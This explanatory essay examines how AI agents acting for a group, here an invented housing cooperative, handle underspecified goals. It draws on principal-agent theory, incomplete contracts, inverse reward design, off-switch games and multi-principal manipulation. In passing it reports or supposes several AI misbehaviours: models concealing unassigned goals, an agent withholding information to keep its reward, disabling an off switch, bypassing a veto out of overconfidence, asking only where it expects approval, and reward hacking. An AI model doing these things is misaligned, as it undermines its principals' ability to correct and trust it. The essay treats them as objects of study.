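# Specifying goals and overseeing AI agents that act for groups whose preferences are unstated

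## What it means to act for a group that has not said what it wants

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works on a task over many steps and chooses each step itself. It reads messages, operates other software and, with permission, spends money. It may work for one user or for a group. Working for a group is harder because the members may disagree, may never have discussed the issue, and tend to leave most of what they want out of the instructions.

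A hypothetical housing cooperative has 100 members who jointly own their block of flats. At a general meeting, they vote to give an AI agent the year's maintenance budget and instruct it to "look after the building". The agent can collect quotes, book contractors and pay invoices. Nobody at the meeting mentions whether the garden counts as part of the building, or whether a cheap repair that lasts five years is better than an expensive one that lasts thirty.

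The cooperative is invented, but real housing organisations often skip the same conversation. In the survey for Housing LIN's *AI State of the Nation Report* (2026), on specialist and supported housing in the UK, only five of 40 respondents had involved residents in decisions about AI. The sample is small and the most common uses were tasks such as administration and research, so this is weak evidence about agents that hold budgets. But it suggests that organisations adopt AI first and consult residents later, if at all.

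The principal is the person or group an agent acts for, here the 100 members. A principal made up of many people who may disagree is a collective. The mandate is the written set of goals, limits and permissions that the collective gives its agent. The cooperative's mandate consists of four words and a sum of money. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper on AI assistants, Dias Ferreira (2026) adds that the principal must be able to revoke a mandate, and distinguishes the principal from the delegator and the owner. The delegator assigns the task, as the treasurer might by typing in the instruction. The owner, which may well be a software company, keeps the program running and can shut it down. If the members vote to dismiss the agent, it immediately loses its authority to act for them, but the program keeps running until the owner stops it.

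### The principal-agent problem

Anyone who delegates work faces what economists call the principal-agent problem. The agent may have different aims from the principal, and it usually knows things the principal does not. A human building manager might overstate his experience before the cooperative hires him (hidden information, or "adverse selection") or take long lunches afterwards (hidden action, or "moral hazard"). LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, lists a further difficulty, non-verifiability, in which the cooperative's members may know that a job was done badly but be unable to prove it in court.

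The textbook remedy for effort that a principal cannot observe is to pay for results. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates this with a goldmine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner works. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one in three to two in three. The miner's utility from a wage of w dollars is √w, and working hard reduces his utility by 10. On a fixed wage he idles, so the owner pays him nothing and expects $1,000. If the owner instead pays a bonus only for a good find, the miner's expected utility is ⅔√w − 10 from hard work and ⅓√w from idling, so he has no reason to work hard until the bonus reaches $900. The paper gives the threshold as $100, and so an expected profit of about $1,433, but this appears to be an error, because under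 the paper's own payoffs a miner offered $100 still does better by idling. With a $900 bonus, the owner's expected profit is $900, which is less than he gets by paying nothing. A principal can therefore know what payment would induce hard work and still be better off not offering it.

A program is not paid, so it is not obvious how bonuses would apply to it. Rauba and colleagues recommend other tools from the same body of theory, such as closer monitoring to address hidden action and stricter testing before deployment to address hidden information.

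It is also less clear where an AI agent's different aims would come from. LaCroix argues that an artificial agent has no values of its own, only the aims somebody programmed, and that these go wrong because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. If the cooperative's agent counts closed repair requests as success, it will close them even if the damp behind the plaster remains. Rauba and colleagues partly disagree, citing experiments in simulated settings where language models pursued goals that nobody had given them and concealed the fact. If such behaviour carries over to ordinary use, better instructions will not be enough. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) point out in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* that incompetence is a separate way to fail. An agent with the right aims may still misread a surveyor's report.

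There is less dispute about unequal information. Rauba and colleagues give three reasons to expect it with language models. The agent has read material that its principal has not. Its behaviour depends on many numerical parameters that people can inspect but can barely interpret. And it typically composes its explanation for a decision afterwards, so the explanation may not match the reasoning that produced the decision.

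These problems get worse when an agent has several principals. The more people it serves, the fewer specific preferences they all share, and LaCroix argues that what they still share is too abstract to guide the agent. "Look after the building" won 100 votes because it left the specific decisions open. An agent can also serve some members well and others badly on the same day, so there may be no single answer to whether it is "aligned" with the cooperative.

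Members can also create problems for one another. A member on the top floor may write to the agent every week about the roof and get more of the budget spent on it. The other 99 may each assume that somebody else is reading the monthly accounts, or several may check the same invoice while nobody checks the rest. Economists call this the multiple-principal problem, and one standard response is to elect a board that gives the agent a single set of instructions. This helps, but the board is then also an agent of the members, with its own aims and information.

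### Three sorts of unstated preference

The cooperative's silence covers three quite different situations.

A preference may exist without anyone having voiced it. A nurse on the second floor works nights and has known for years that she wants no drilling before two in the afternoon, but nobody has asked her. The remedy is elicitation, which means finding out what people want by asking, interviewing or observing them. It takes effort, and some members will not answer, but there is a preference to discover.

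Other preferences have not formed yet. The gas boiler has perhaps four years left, after which the members must choose between a new boiler and a heat pump. Most members have never thought about it. If the agent sends them a questionnaire tomorrow, it may well get 100 answers, but some will depend on whether the form gave the cost per month or over twenty years.

Political theorists know this difficulty from human representatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes a "constructivist" school which holds that being represented shapes people's preferences, so a representative cannot simply collect preferences that already exist. Thomas Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* takes a middle position in which a group can exist before anyone represents it and still be partly shaped by being represented. This seems right for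 the boiler case. The members have a stake in warm flats before the agent writes anything, but the agent's description of the options will help shape the opinion it later reports.

Finally, some preferences could not have formed, because nobody foresaw the situation. A contractor digging out a drain breaks into a walled-up cellar that is not on any plan and supports part of the rear wall. The agent has until evening to choose between filling the cellar with concrete, which is cheap but permanent, and propping the wall, which is expensive but reversible. The members will have views once they hear of the cellar, but the agent must act first. Interviewing them earlier would not have produced an answer, because nobody knew the cellar existed. Economists study such gaps in the theory of incomplete contracts.

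### When the members change and when the agent changes

Suppose that after three years the members look through the accounts and dislike what they see.

One possibility is agent drift, a change over time in the agent's behaviour away from its mandate. As the agent learns from experience, it gives more and more jobs to the contractors who reply fastest, and by the third year quick repairs have replaced good ones. The other possibility is value change, a change over time in what the members of the collective want. The agent behaves as it did in the first year, but thirty flats have changed hands, and the new owners, who have small children, care more about the courtyard than the façade.

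The complaint sounds the same whether the agent has drifted from its mandate or the group's values have changed, but the two cases need opposite remedies. If the agent has drifted, the members should hold it to its mandate by correcting it, narrowing its permissions, or dismissing it. If the group's values have changed, the members need a new mandate, because holding the agent to the old one would enforce the wishes of people who have moved away. To tell the cases apart, the members need dated records of what they wanted in the first year and what the agent did that year. Without those records, they will have to argue from memory at the general meeting.

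Legislatures that set up government agencies face a similar pair of risks. An agency may depart from the legislators' views, which political scientists call "bureaucratic drift", or a future legislature may change the policy, which they call "coalitional drift". *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011), a survey of American work on the subject, lists reducing each risk among legislators' possible aims. *A Race for the Regs* explains that a new majority can change policy without repealing the old law, by using oversight and budgets to push agencies to apply it differently. Scholars have long argued over whether protecting against one risk reduces protection against the other, since an agency that closely obeys today's legislators will presumably obey their successors just as closely.

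The comparison fails in one respect, because a later majority is a rival to the legislators who passed a law, while the cooperative's later members are the agent's principal. They have at least as good a claim to direct the agent as the people who voted three years ago. A safeguard that ties the agent to its original instructions therefore has to leave the members a way to change them.

A mandate can also become outdated when neither the members nor the agent has changed. Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, start from the observation that a fixed statute's effects change with circumstances. If the cooperative requires three quotes for every job, the rule works while ten plumbers serve the district but holds up every plumbing repair once there are only two. LaCroix makes a more general, structural argument that any arrangement that assumes a fixed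 objective, stable information and a uniform principal will eventually fail, but does not estimate how soon.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theory has two classic answers to what a representative should do when the people they act for have given no instruction, or a bad one. The representative can act as a delegate, who follows the people's expressed wishes, or as a trustee, who uses their own judgement about the people's interests.

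The best-known defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given on 3 November 1774, just after the city elected him to Parliament. His fellow member for Bristol had spoken in favour of binding instructions from voters. Burke replied that a representative owes his constituents not only his industry but also his judgement, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Some parts of his argument hold up better than others when the representative is a program looking after a block of flats.

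Burke complained that under binding instructions the decision comes before the discussion, and that the people who decide may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments. His complaint applies well here, because the agent has the surveyor's report, which the members did not have when they wrote their four words. Burke conceded that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail, but he argued that it is a matter of reason. A cooperative has to decide both kinds of question, such as whether the boiler is safe, which takes judgement, and what colour the stairwell should be, which is purely a matter of will. Finally, Burke argued that Parliament serves one nation with one interest. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin observes in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that interest, for Burke, "has an objective, impersonal, unattached reality". A sound roof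 is close to an interest of that kind. The choice between lower charges now and a better building in twenty years is not, because it divides a member of eighty from a member of thirty.

Voters could still hold Burke to account even though he acted as a trustee. According to an introduction to his speech in the Econlib edition, he went against Bristol's wishes on several issues, saw that he could not win there in 1780, and withdrew from the poll. The penalty was mild, because his patron then gave him a safe seat elsewhere.

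Pitkin thought both camps were right about part of what representation means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that the representative must act in the principal's interest and respond to the principal's wishes. The representative does not need an actual instruction, but those wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant". This fits the cellar example, where the members have no wish about the cellar at four in the afternoon but would have one if they knew. The agent should act in a way they would not object to once they learned of it.

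Relying on Pitkin's account raises two difficulties. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that Pitkin never adequately explains how to identify people's objective interests, and ends up judging representatives by the reasons they give for going against their constituents. Judging an AI agent this way depends on its explanations, which, as Rauba and colleagues warn, may not reflect how it decided. A lack of objection also proves little, since a member who never opens the monthly report does not object to anything in it.

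When a principal gives clear instructions on a matter of taste, a delegate and a trustee do the same thing, so an agent can put off choosing between the two roles for a long time. It has to choose when the group has said nothing, because a strict delegate then has no instruction to carry out. A delegate can wait and ask, but waiting is itself a decision when water is coming through the ceiling, and asking 100 people about every tap saves them no work. Once the agent guesses what the members would say, it is using its own judgement and has become at least partly a trustee. Researchers have already tried language models in both roles, for example in *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025).

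The cooperative need not choose one role for everything. Andrew Rehfeld, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, argues that the old debate combines three separate questions: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgement it relies on, and how far it responds to the threat of dismissal. An agent could aim at the good of the whole building, rely on its own judgement about pipes and the members' judgement about paint, and remain open to dismissal throughout. But someone would have to write these choices into the mandate, and the members wrote only "look after the building".

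### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on how such arrangements work comes in several forms. Formal theory derives results from assumptions about what members want and what the agent can observe. A proof that no voting rule can meet certain conditions, for example, saves a housing cooperative from searching for one, but only if the proof's assumptions hold there. Controlled experiments change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the agent's question, and measure the effect. They can establish causes, but the participants are generally volunteers or simulated people who don't have to live with the results.

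Records of deployed systems show what people and agents did when making real decisions. They rarely include a comparison group, so they are better at showing what happened than why. Public consultations collect what people say they want from AI, but they cover only the people who took part and the questions they were asked. Case reports from organisations that run agents include failures that no experimenter thought to set up. A single accurate report proves that a failure can happen, but not how often it does, because organisations choose which of their failures to publish.

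## Theory: why a goal cannot be written out in full, and how an agent can handle the gaps

The members of the housing cooperative could expand "look after the building" into a forty-page mandate, which might settle what to do with the garden, how many quotes to get and when drilling is allowed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that a mandate of any length would still have gaps, for reasons that economists and lawyers have studied for decades in contracts between people.

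The benchmark is the complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Under such a contract, the agent would always do best by doing what the principal wants. People can hardly ever write one. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. In AI, the counterpart of the contract is the reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing a program might do. The program is then trained to make that number as large as possible, or plans its actions to do so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call mistakes in reward functions "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

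### Why contracts and reward functions have gaps

The most familiar reason is that people cannot think of everything. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing video game, and the program learned to score highly by circling a group of targets without finishing the race. The cooperative's walled-up cellar is the same kind of gap.

Many more gaps remain because filling them would take too much effort. The members could decide in advance which of several hundred possible faults justifies a weekend call-out, but the list would take more evenings than the faults are worth. For the same reason, designers leave out contingencies that they could have coded for.

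Some wishes are hard to put in a contract because nobody could check whether they had been met. Economists call a condition non-contractible if the parties cannot observe it, cannot describe it unambiguously or cannot prove it to a court at reasonable cost. "Keep the stairwell pleasant" is non-contractible on at least two of these grounds. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the AI counterpart as an unsolved learning problem, in which the designer can recognise good behaviour but has no technique for turning that judgement into a signal that a program can learn from.

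Parties may also sensibly leave a gap that they could have closed. Two firms that expect to know more next year may leave a term open and plan to renegotiate, as the cooperative might leave heating out of the mandate until a surveyor has seen the boiler. The firms may instead leave the term to a judge or arbitrator, who will know how things turned out. Designers who release a system and revise its reward function later are also planning to renegotiate. The terms of an old contract shape the bargaining over its replacement, and a sufficiently capable agent that expects a new reward function might withhold information to keep the old one.

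Finally, parties to a contract sometimes leave out a contingency on purpose, because raising it would reveal something they know. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this reason applies less clearly to AI, since designers do not bargain with their machines. It applies well to a collective, though, where an owner of a ground-floor flat who plans to sell may prefer a mandate that doesn't mention damp.

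A modern language model's reward function is learned rather than written by hand, but it is still incomplete. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the usual formula puts the chance that people prefer the first at exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), so a lead of one point means about 73%. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, describe the learned reward function as another incomplete contract, because the scores reflect people's values only in the cases that somebody compared. A model may learn, for instance, that long answers score well even when they help nobody. A cooperative that uses an agent built on such a model therefore depends on two incomplete specifications, the developer's reward function and the cooperative's own mandate.

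### What happens to the tasks that nobody measures

A reward that covers only some of an agent's tasks can draw effort away from the rest. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in 1991 for employees with several duties, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the result to AI. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, only test practice earns them money, so they spend more time on it and less on creative problem-solving. The school may do better with a fixed salary, even though test scores are easy to measure. A related economics paper from 1994 describes a garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to mislead customers about what needs repairing.

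An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. The cooperative's agent has 100 hours a month to divide between closing repair requests and tracing the causes of damp. Both have diminishing returns, and the members value c hours of closing requests and d hours of tracing damp at √c + √d. An even split is best, with a value of about 14.1. But the agent's score counts closed requests in full and includes only a third of the value of tracing damp, because most of that value comes from preventing damp that would otherwise appear. An agent that maximises √c + ⅓√d spends 90 hours on requests and 10 on damp, and the members get about 12.6. If the score ignores damp altogether, the agent spends all 100 hours on requests and the members get 10.

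The remedy is to score closed requests at a third of their value too. The agent then returns to an even split, although its score now understates the value of closed requests, which it used to measure perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make the same point about self-driving cars. Designers can easily reward speed but can reward courtesy to other drivers only unreliably, so they may have to reward speed less than they could. A weaker bonus might lead a human employee to work less, but a program would keep working just as hard, and only the ratio between the two weights affects how it divides its time. The remedy should therefore have less of a downside with AI, but it requires some signal for the neglected task, even a weak one.

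Another remedy from economics is to "sell the firm" to the agent, so that the agent bears all the consequences of its decisions. A program can't own a block of flats, but its designer can score it on more of those consequences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a photo-tagging system could be scored on a social network's size, advertising revenue and bad publicity as well as on its tags. They think all three probably got worse when Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas. The cooperative could likewise score its agent on heating bills, insurance claims and the sale prices of flats. But these signals arrive late, and sale prices matter more to members who are leaving than to those who stay.

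### Filling the gaps from law and shared norms

The main proposal in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* starts from an example of an incomplete contract that works. A firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room. If a vase is in her path, she walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. A robot with the same reward would knock it over. The worker knows that her employer, a court or her colleagues would blame her for breaking the vase, and a lawyer would find an implied term in her contract that forbids it. A large body of law and custom fills the gaps in what she signed.

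Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI agents need to draw on that body too. They think building in a list of approved norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Instead, the agent would have to predict how the relevant community would judge an act in its circumstances, and count predicted condemnation against the act. For example, most people will forgive a broken vase if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, but they may not if the patients regard the vase as sacred.

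Stanczak, Hadfield and colleagues use the term "normative competence" for the ability to judge what is appropriate in a given context. A language model without it might recommend a bar in a region that prohibits alcohol. Norms also change, so a model that learned them from old text will be out of date. A competent agent would have to notice complaints and refusals, work out which of its actions provoked them, and know which body settles doubtful cases.

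The law already has a method for filling gaps in an agent's instructions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) illustrates it with an office errand. At three in the afternoon, a manager hands an assistant a document that must reach a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and says only that it is urgent. Couriers offer to take it for $75, $100 or $150, and the assistant chooses the $150 service. Under American agency law, he had implied authority to do so if he reasonably believed that the manager's instruction covered it, judged by what a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have done. He probably passes that test, because the document was urgent and he had no other guidance. The less a principal specifies, the wider the agent's implied authority. A principal who leaves a lot open, such as a group of 100 people who wrote a four-word instruction,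 must accept any reasonable choice, even one that the principal regrets.

A human agent also owes fiduciary duties, above all loyalty, which means putting the principal's interests ahead of the agent's own. Because of this duty, the principal does not have to list every form of self-dealing in advance. Desai and Riedl use agency law to specify harms that engineers should design against. They do not want courts to treat software as a legal agent, because they fear this would help companies avoid responsibility for what their products do. They would add loyalty to the usual aim of making models helpful, harmless and honest. For example, a user might ask an agent to buy a record player for under $450, and the agent might pay $350 when another shop sells the identical model for $300. The agent has been helpful, but if it chose the more expensive shop because that shop pays a commission to the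 agent's maker, it has also been disloyal. Desai and Riedl would also add disclosure that an AI agent is acting for someone.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, doubt that software can meet such duties. One company trains the model, another may host it and a third builds the product, and each can shape the agent's behaviour through instructions the user never sees. Human agents stay loyal partly because they could lose money, reputation or freedom if they were disloyal, and a program has none of these. The legal duty of care compares an agent with a reasonable member of the same profession, but AI agents have no licensing exams or malpractice cases on which to base such a standard.

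A fiduciary duty works for people because it relies on the agent's own judgement in situations that nobody described. Cheong and colleagues' most damaging argument is that, for an AI agent, the duty becomes a design specification that somebody must anticipate and encode, so the rule meant to fill the gaps is itself incomplete. This counts against simply adding loyalty to a list of training aims, but it counts less against Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who want the agent to consult outside norms when it acts. Experiments are needed to find out whether an agent can do that reliably, since neither the economics nor the law can settle it.

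#### Whose norms apply when the members disagree

The vase is a convenient example because nearly everyone would condemn breaking it. The cooperative's hardest gaps are questions that neither law nor custom settles, such as whether a roof repair should last five years or thirty. A member of eighty and a member of thirty can have good reasons for different answers. An agent that tries to predict what the community would condemn may find that half of it would condemn each option. Shared norms therefore fill the gaps where members silently agree, but leave many open where members are divided. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept something close to this when they note that any coherent measure of social welfare depends on collective judgements about which values to pursue, and so will conflict with some people's values.

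Cheong and colleagues point out that, under agency law, an agent may serve several principals only with the informed consent of all of them. A 100-member cooperative can avoid collecting each member's consent if it is a legal entity, because the entity is then the single principal and its rules determine who speaks for it. An agent for an online community with no legal form and no agreed rules would still need every member's consent.

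This suggests a more modest use for norms, which is to predict who should make a decision. Members who disagree about the roof may still agree that the general meeting should decide something that big, but not whether to fix a dripping tap. An agent that can predict this can tell when to stop and ask, even if it cannot predict what the meeting will decide.

### Reading the written goal as evidence

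Another approach starts from the written goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that takes her reward function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way. But Alice would have written the same function whether or not she minded lava, because the maps she considered had none, so the function is no evidence of whether she minds it.

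The method assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If w is the true goal and w̃ is the reward function that the designer wrote, then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × the expected value, judged by w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in that environment)

where β stands for the designer's skill. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the written function to the probable goal. Suppose it starts with even odds between "lava is harmless" and "lava is a disaster". On maps without lava, both possibilities give every behaviour the same value, so both make Alice's function equally likely and the odds stay even. The odds on grass move sharply, because a designer who liked grass would hardly have penalised it.

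In the paper's simulations, lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that took the reward literally often drove into it. Robots that used the inference mostly avoided it, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the familiar terrain types, which could make lava look like the target.

The cooperative's instruction to "look after the building" is good evidence of what the members want done about the gutters, which they had in mind, but almost no evidence about the hidden cellar. The agent still has to decide how to act on that uncertainty. A robot that maximises expected reward averages over the goals it considers plausible and acts as if the average were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot plan for the worst of those goals. In the cellar, this would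 favour propping the wall, which is the reversible option. The drawback is that the robot also avoids good surprises, and the researchers concede that it would steer round an unexpected pot of gold.

The method also works only if there is a true goal to recover. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, describes the true reward as one that the designer "knows implicitly". That fits the night-shift nurse but not the choice between a gas boiler and a heat pump, where no preference exists and the method could still return a precise estimate of one.

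### When it pays to ask first

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would be key to improving on blanket caution. Assistance games make asking and watching part of the agent's task. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the situation s, on what each of them does, and on the goal θ. The human knows θ, but the assistant has only probabilities for what θ might be, which it updates as it watches the human act. The assistant does well only if it serves the real goal, so within the model it gains nothing by deceiving the human to win approval, and it has a reason to find out what the human wants.

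The best-known result about such games comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot makes a single decision. It can carry out a plan at once and bypass human control, propose the plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human may approve the plan or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the plan's value to the human, U, as a random number that only the human knows.

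Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U weighted by the robot's probabilities. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, a human who judges correctly approves the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never below either U or 0, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could turn out either positive or negative.

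Suppose the cooperative's agent plans to replace the old boiler with a new one. It estimates a 0.9 probability that the replacement is worth +10 to the members and a 0.1 probability that it is worth −20, perhaps because they would hate to depend on gas for another fifteen years. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. If the agent asks first and the members judge correctly, they veto the replacement when it would be bad for them, so deferring has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The difference of 2 is the expected damage that the veto prevents.

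Members also make mistakes. If they misjudge with probability e, they approve a good boiler with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−20) × e = 9 − 11e

which falls below 7 once e exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18. Delay lowers the limit further. If waiting for the next general meeting costs 1, asking pays only while the members err less than about 9% of the time, and if waiting costs 2 or more, asking never pays. That is why it makes sense to consult 100 people about a boiler but not about a tap.

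A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people err less often when more is at stake, and put the chance of approval at 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β now means a less reliable human. With β = 5, the members would wrongly refuse the good boiler about 12% of the time but approve the bad one less than 2% of the time, and deferring would be worth about 7.9. This assumption makes asking more attractive when a mistake would be disastrous, provided that people do judge more carefully then. If they judge too poorly, the robot should not defer. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery should not give the toddler an off switch.

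The off switch is valuable because the human's decision depends on U. The robot would never gain by waiting for a random shutdown that was as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one. The members' veto therefore helps only if they know enough to judge the plan. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's way in practice. The general meeting has formal authority over the boiler, but only the agent has read the surveyor's report. In the model, the agent has every reason to share it. If a clear summary cut the members' error rate from 20% to 5%, the value of deferring would rise from 6.8 to 8.45.

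### The agent that has finished learning

The main objection, which follows from the same arithmetic, is that as the agent learns what the members want, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to ask. In the table, the boiler's stakes stay at +10 and −20, and only the agent's confidence that the plan is good changes.

| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
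|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 − 13e | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves prove the case in the last row, where a robot that is certain what the plan is worth defers only to a human who never errs. Every real group makes mistakes. If a cooperative relied on its agent's uncertainty to keep the agent under control, that control would weaken as the agent gained experience and became more certain.

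One reply is that an agent can know exactly what people value and still lack a fact about the world. It may know how the members weigh cost against comfort, but not that the council will close the street the week the boiler is due. A neighbour who has seen the notice can stop the plan, so the agent still has a reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point in a footnote. The point holds as long as the members know things the agent does not, which becomes less likely as the agent reads more of their post, invoices and council notices.

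Another reply is that the designer should make the agent's confidence match its evidence. According to the paper, an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Designers can't avoid this problem by always keeping the agent's uncertainty high. In the paper's simulations, robots with inflated uncertainty deferred more readily but produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of options they had.

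On this view, an agent that is certain and right needs no correction, but an overconfident agent can wrongly conclude the same about itself. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a good boiler at 0.99 when the evidence supports only 0.9, and the members err 10% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 8.9, so it acts. The true figures are 7 for acting and 7.9 for deferring, so the agent's reasoning has led it to bypass a veto that would have helped. The model offers no remedy for this, and the effects of a mistaken model were left to future work. Members who want protection against a confidently mistaken agent need spending limits and a means of dismissal that work whatever the agent believes.

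Learning would also never finish if the members' wishes kept changing, but an agent would keep asking only if it allowed for such change. The game has a single decision, and the robot's only source of information is the human's choice to press the switch or not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself.

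Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see some promise in treating an agent's readiness to ask as a sign that it shares the members' aims, because an agent loses less from a veto when its aims are close to the principal's. They also see how an agent could exploit this. It could ask often about decisions where it expects agreement, such as the colour of the stairwell, and never about those where it expects disagreement, such as the boiler.

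### From toy problems to Minecraft

Earlier experiments with assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer, because planning under uncertainty about a goal quickly requires too much computation. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in a version of the video game Minecraft, in which a player has the plan of a house and an assistant helps build it without seeing the plan. The site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can hold one of ten types of block (counting empty air), and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

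PPO, a standard trial-and-error training method, produced an assistant that hardly built anything because it learned early in training that most of its guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero instead separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the player's next moves and the likely rewards, and a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games, uses these predictions to plan.

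The researchers tested the assistants with a simulated player on houses that were not in the training data. Working alone, the simulated player completed about 71% of a house and used 200 building actions. The basic PPO assistant left both figures almost unchanged. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed about 80% of the house, the player used 158 actions, and the assistant built 27% of the house. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero's help, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built some walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

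These results largely answer the objection that nobody could compute a solution to a realistic assistance game. They are weaker evidence that the approach would work for a cooperative. There is only one Minecraft player, whose complete plan stays the same throughout, so the assistant only has to discover a preference that already exists, like the nurse's.

### Several principals

When an agent has several principals, the players no longer share a reward, so the principals lose their reason to be honest with the agent. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a simple case in which several people first choose among options that are worth different amounts to each of them. A robot watches and then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Anyone who knows the robot is watching may gain by choosing something other than what they prefer.

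Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) analysed this incentive in a follow-up with the same main title. Suppose four members each show the agent how they would divide the maintenance budget, and the agent adopts the average. Three of them put 20% into the roof. The fourth, who lives under it, wants 40%. If she is honest, the roof gets 25%. If she shows the agent 100%, the roof gets the 40% she wants. For a widely used family of learning methods, Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly work out the most effective exaggeration, so the group can't rely on the calculation being too difficult. They compare the problem to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its users on Twitter in 2016 and was repeating racist comments within 24 hours because pranksters fed it extreme messages. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard shows that no general procedure can remove the incentive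 to exaggerate unless the agent limits itself to two possible outcomes, lets one person choose, or picks at random between such procedures.

They get around the theorem by having the agent learn from choices that have consequences for the person who makes them. The cooperative could give each member a small sum to spend on the building. The top-floor member could still spend all of hers on the roof, but then she would go without the better hall lighting she also wants. In the model, each person maximises β times the payoff from their own choice plus the payoff from what the agent does afterwards. If payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to M, a person who misleads the agent in a single choice loses at least β and gains at most M, so nobody benefits from misleading it when β is greater than M.

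With payoffs from 0 to 10, this condition requires the members' own choices to matter more than ten times as much to them as the agent's. That is hard to meet here, because the cooperative gave the agent the year's budget so that it would make most of the choices. Smaller stakes still help somewhat. With three voters, three options and a simple plurality vote, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that exaggeration or misdirection could benefit a voter across a third of the range of possible preferences when voters have nothing at stake in their demonstrations, and across a ninth when β is 1.

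Honesty would not remove the difficulty entirely. Suppose a new boiler is worth +10 to each of 60 members and −20 to each of the other 40, and all 100 know their own interests perfectly and vote accordingly. The members approve the boiler by 60 votes to 40, although its total value to them is −200. The off-switch argument assumed a human who knows U, but this collective has 100 values of U, one for each member, and somebody must decide how to combine them before an agent can tell whether a veto was a mistake.

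## Theory: turning many people's partial preferences into one goal

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of aggregation, which means combining many people's preferences into one decision or goal. The theory developed around elections. An agent that serves a group also needs an aggregation rule, and it will apply one even if nobody chose it.

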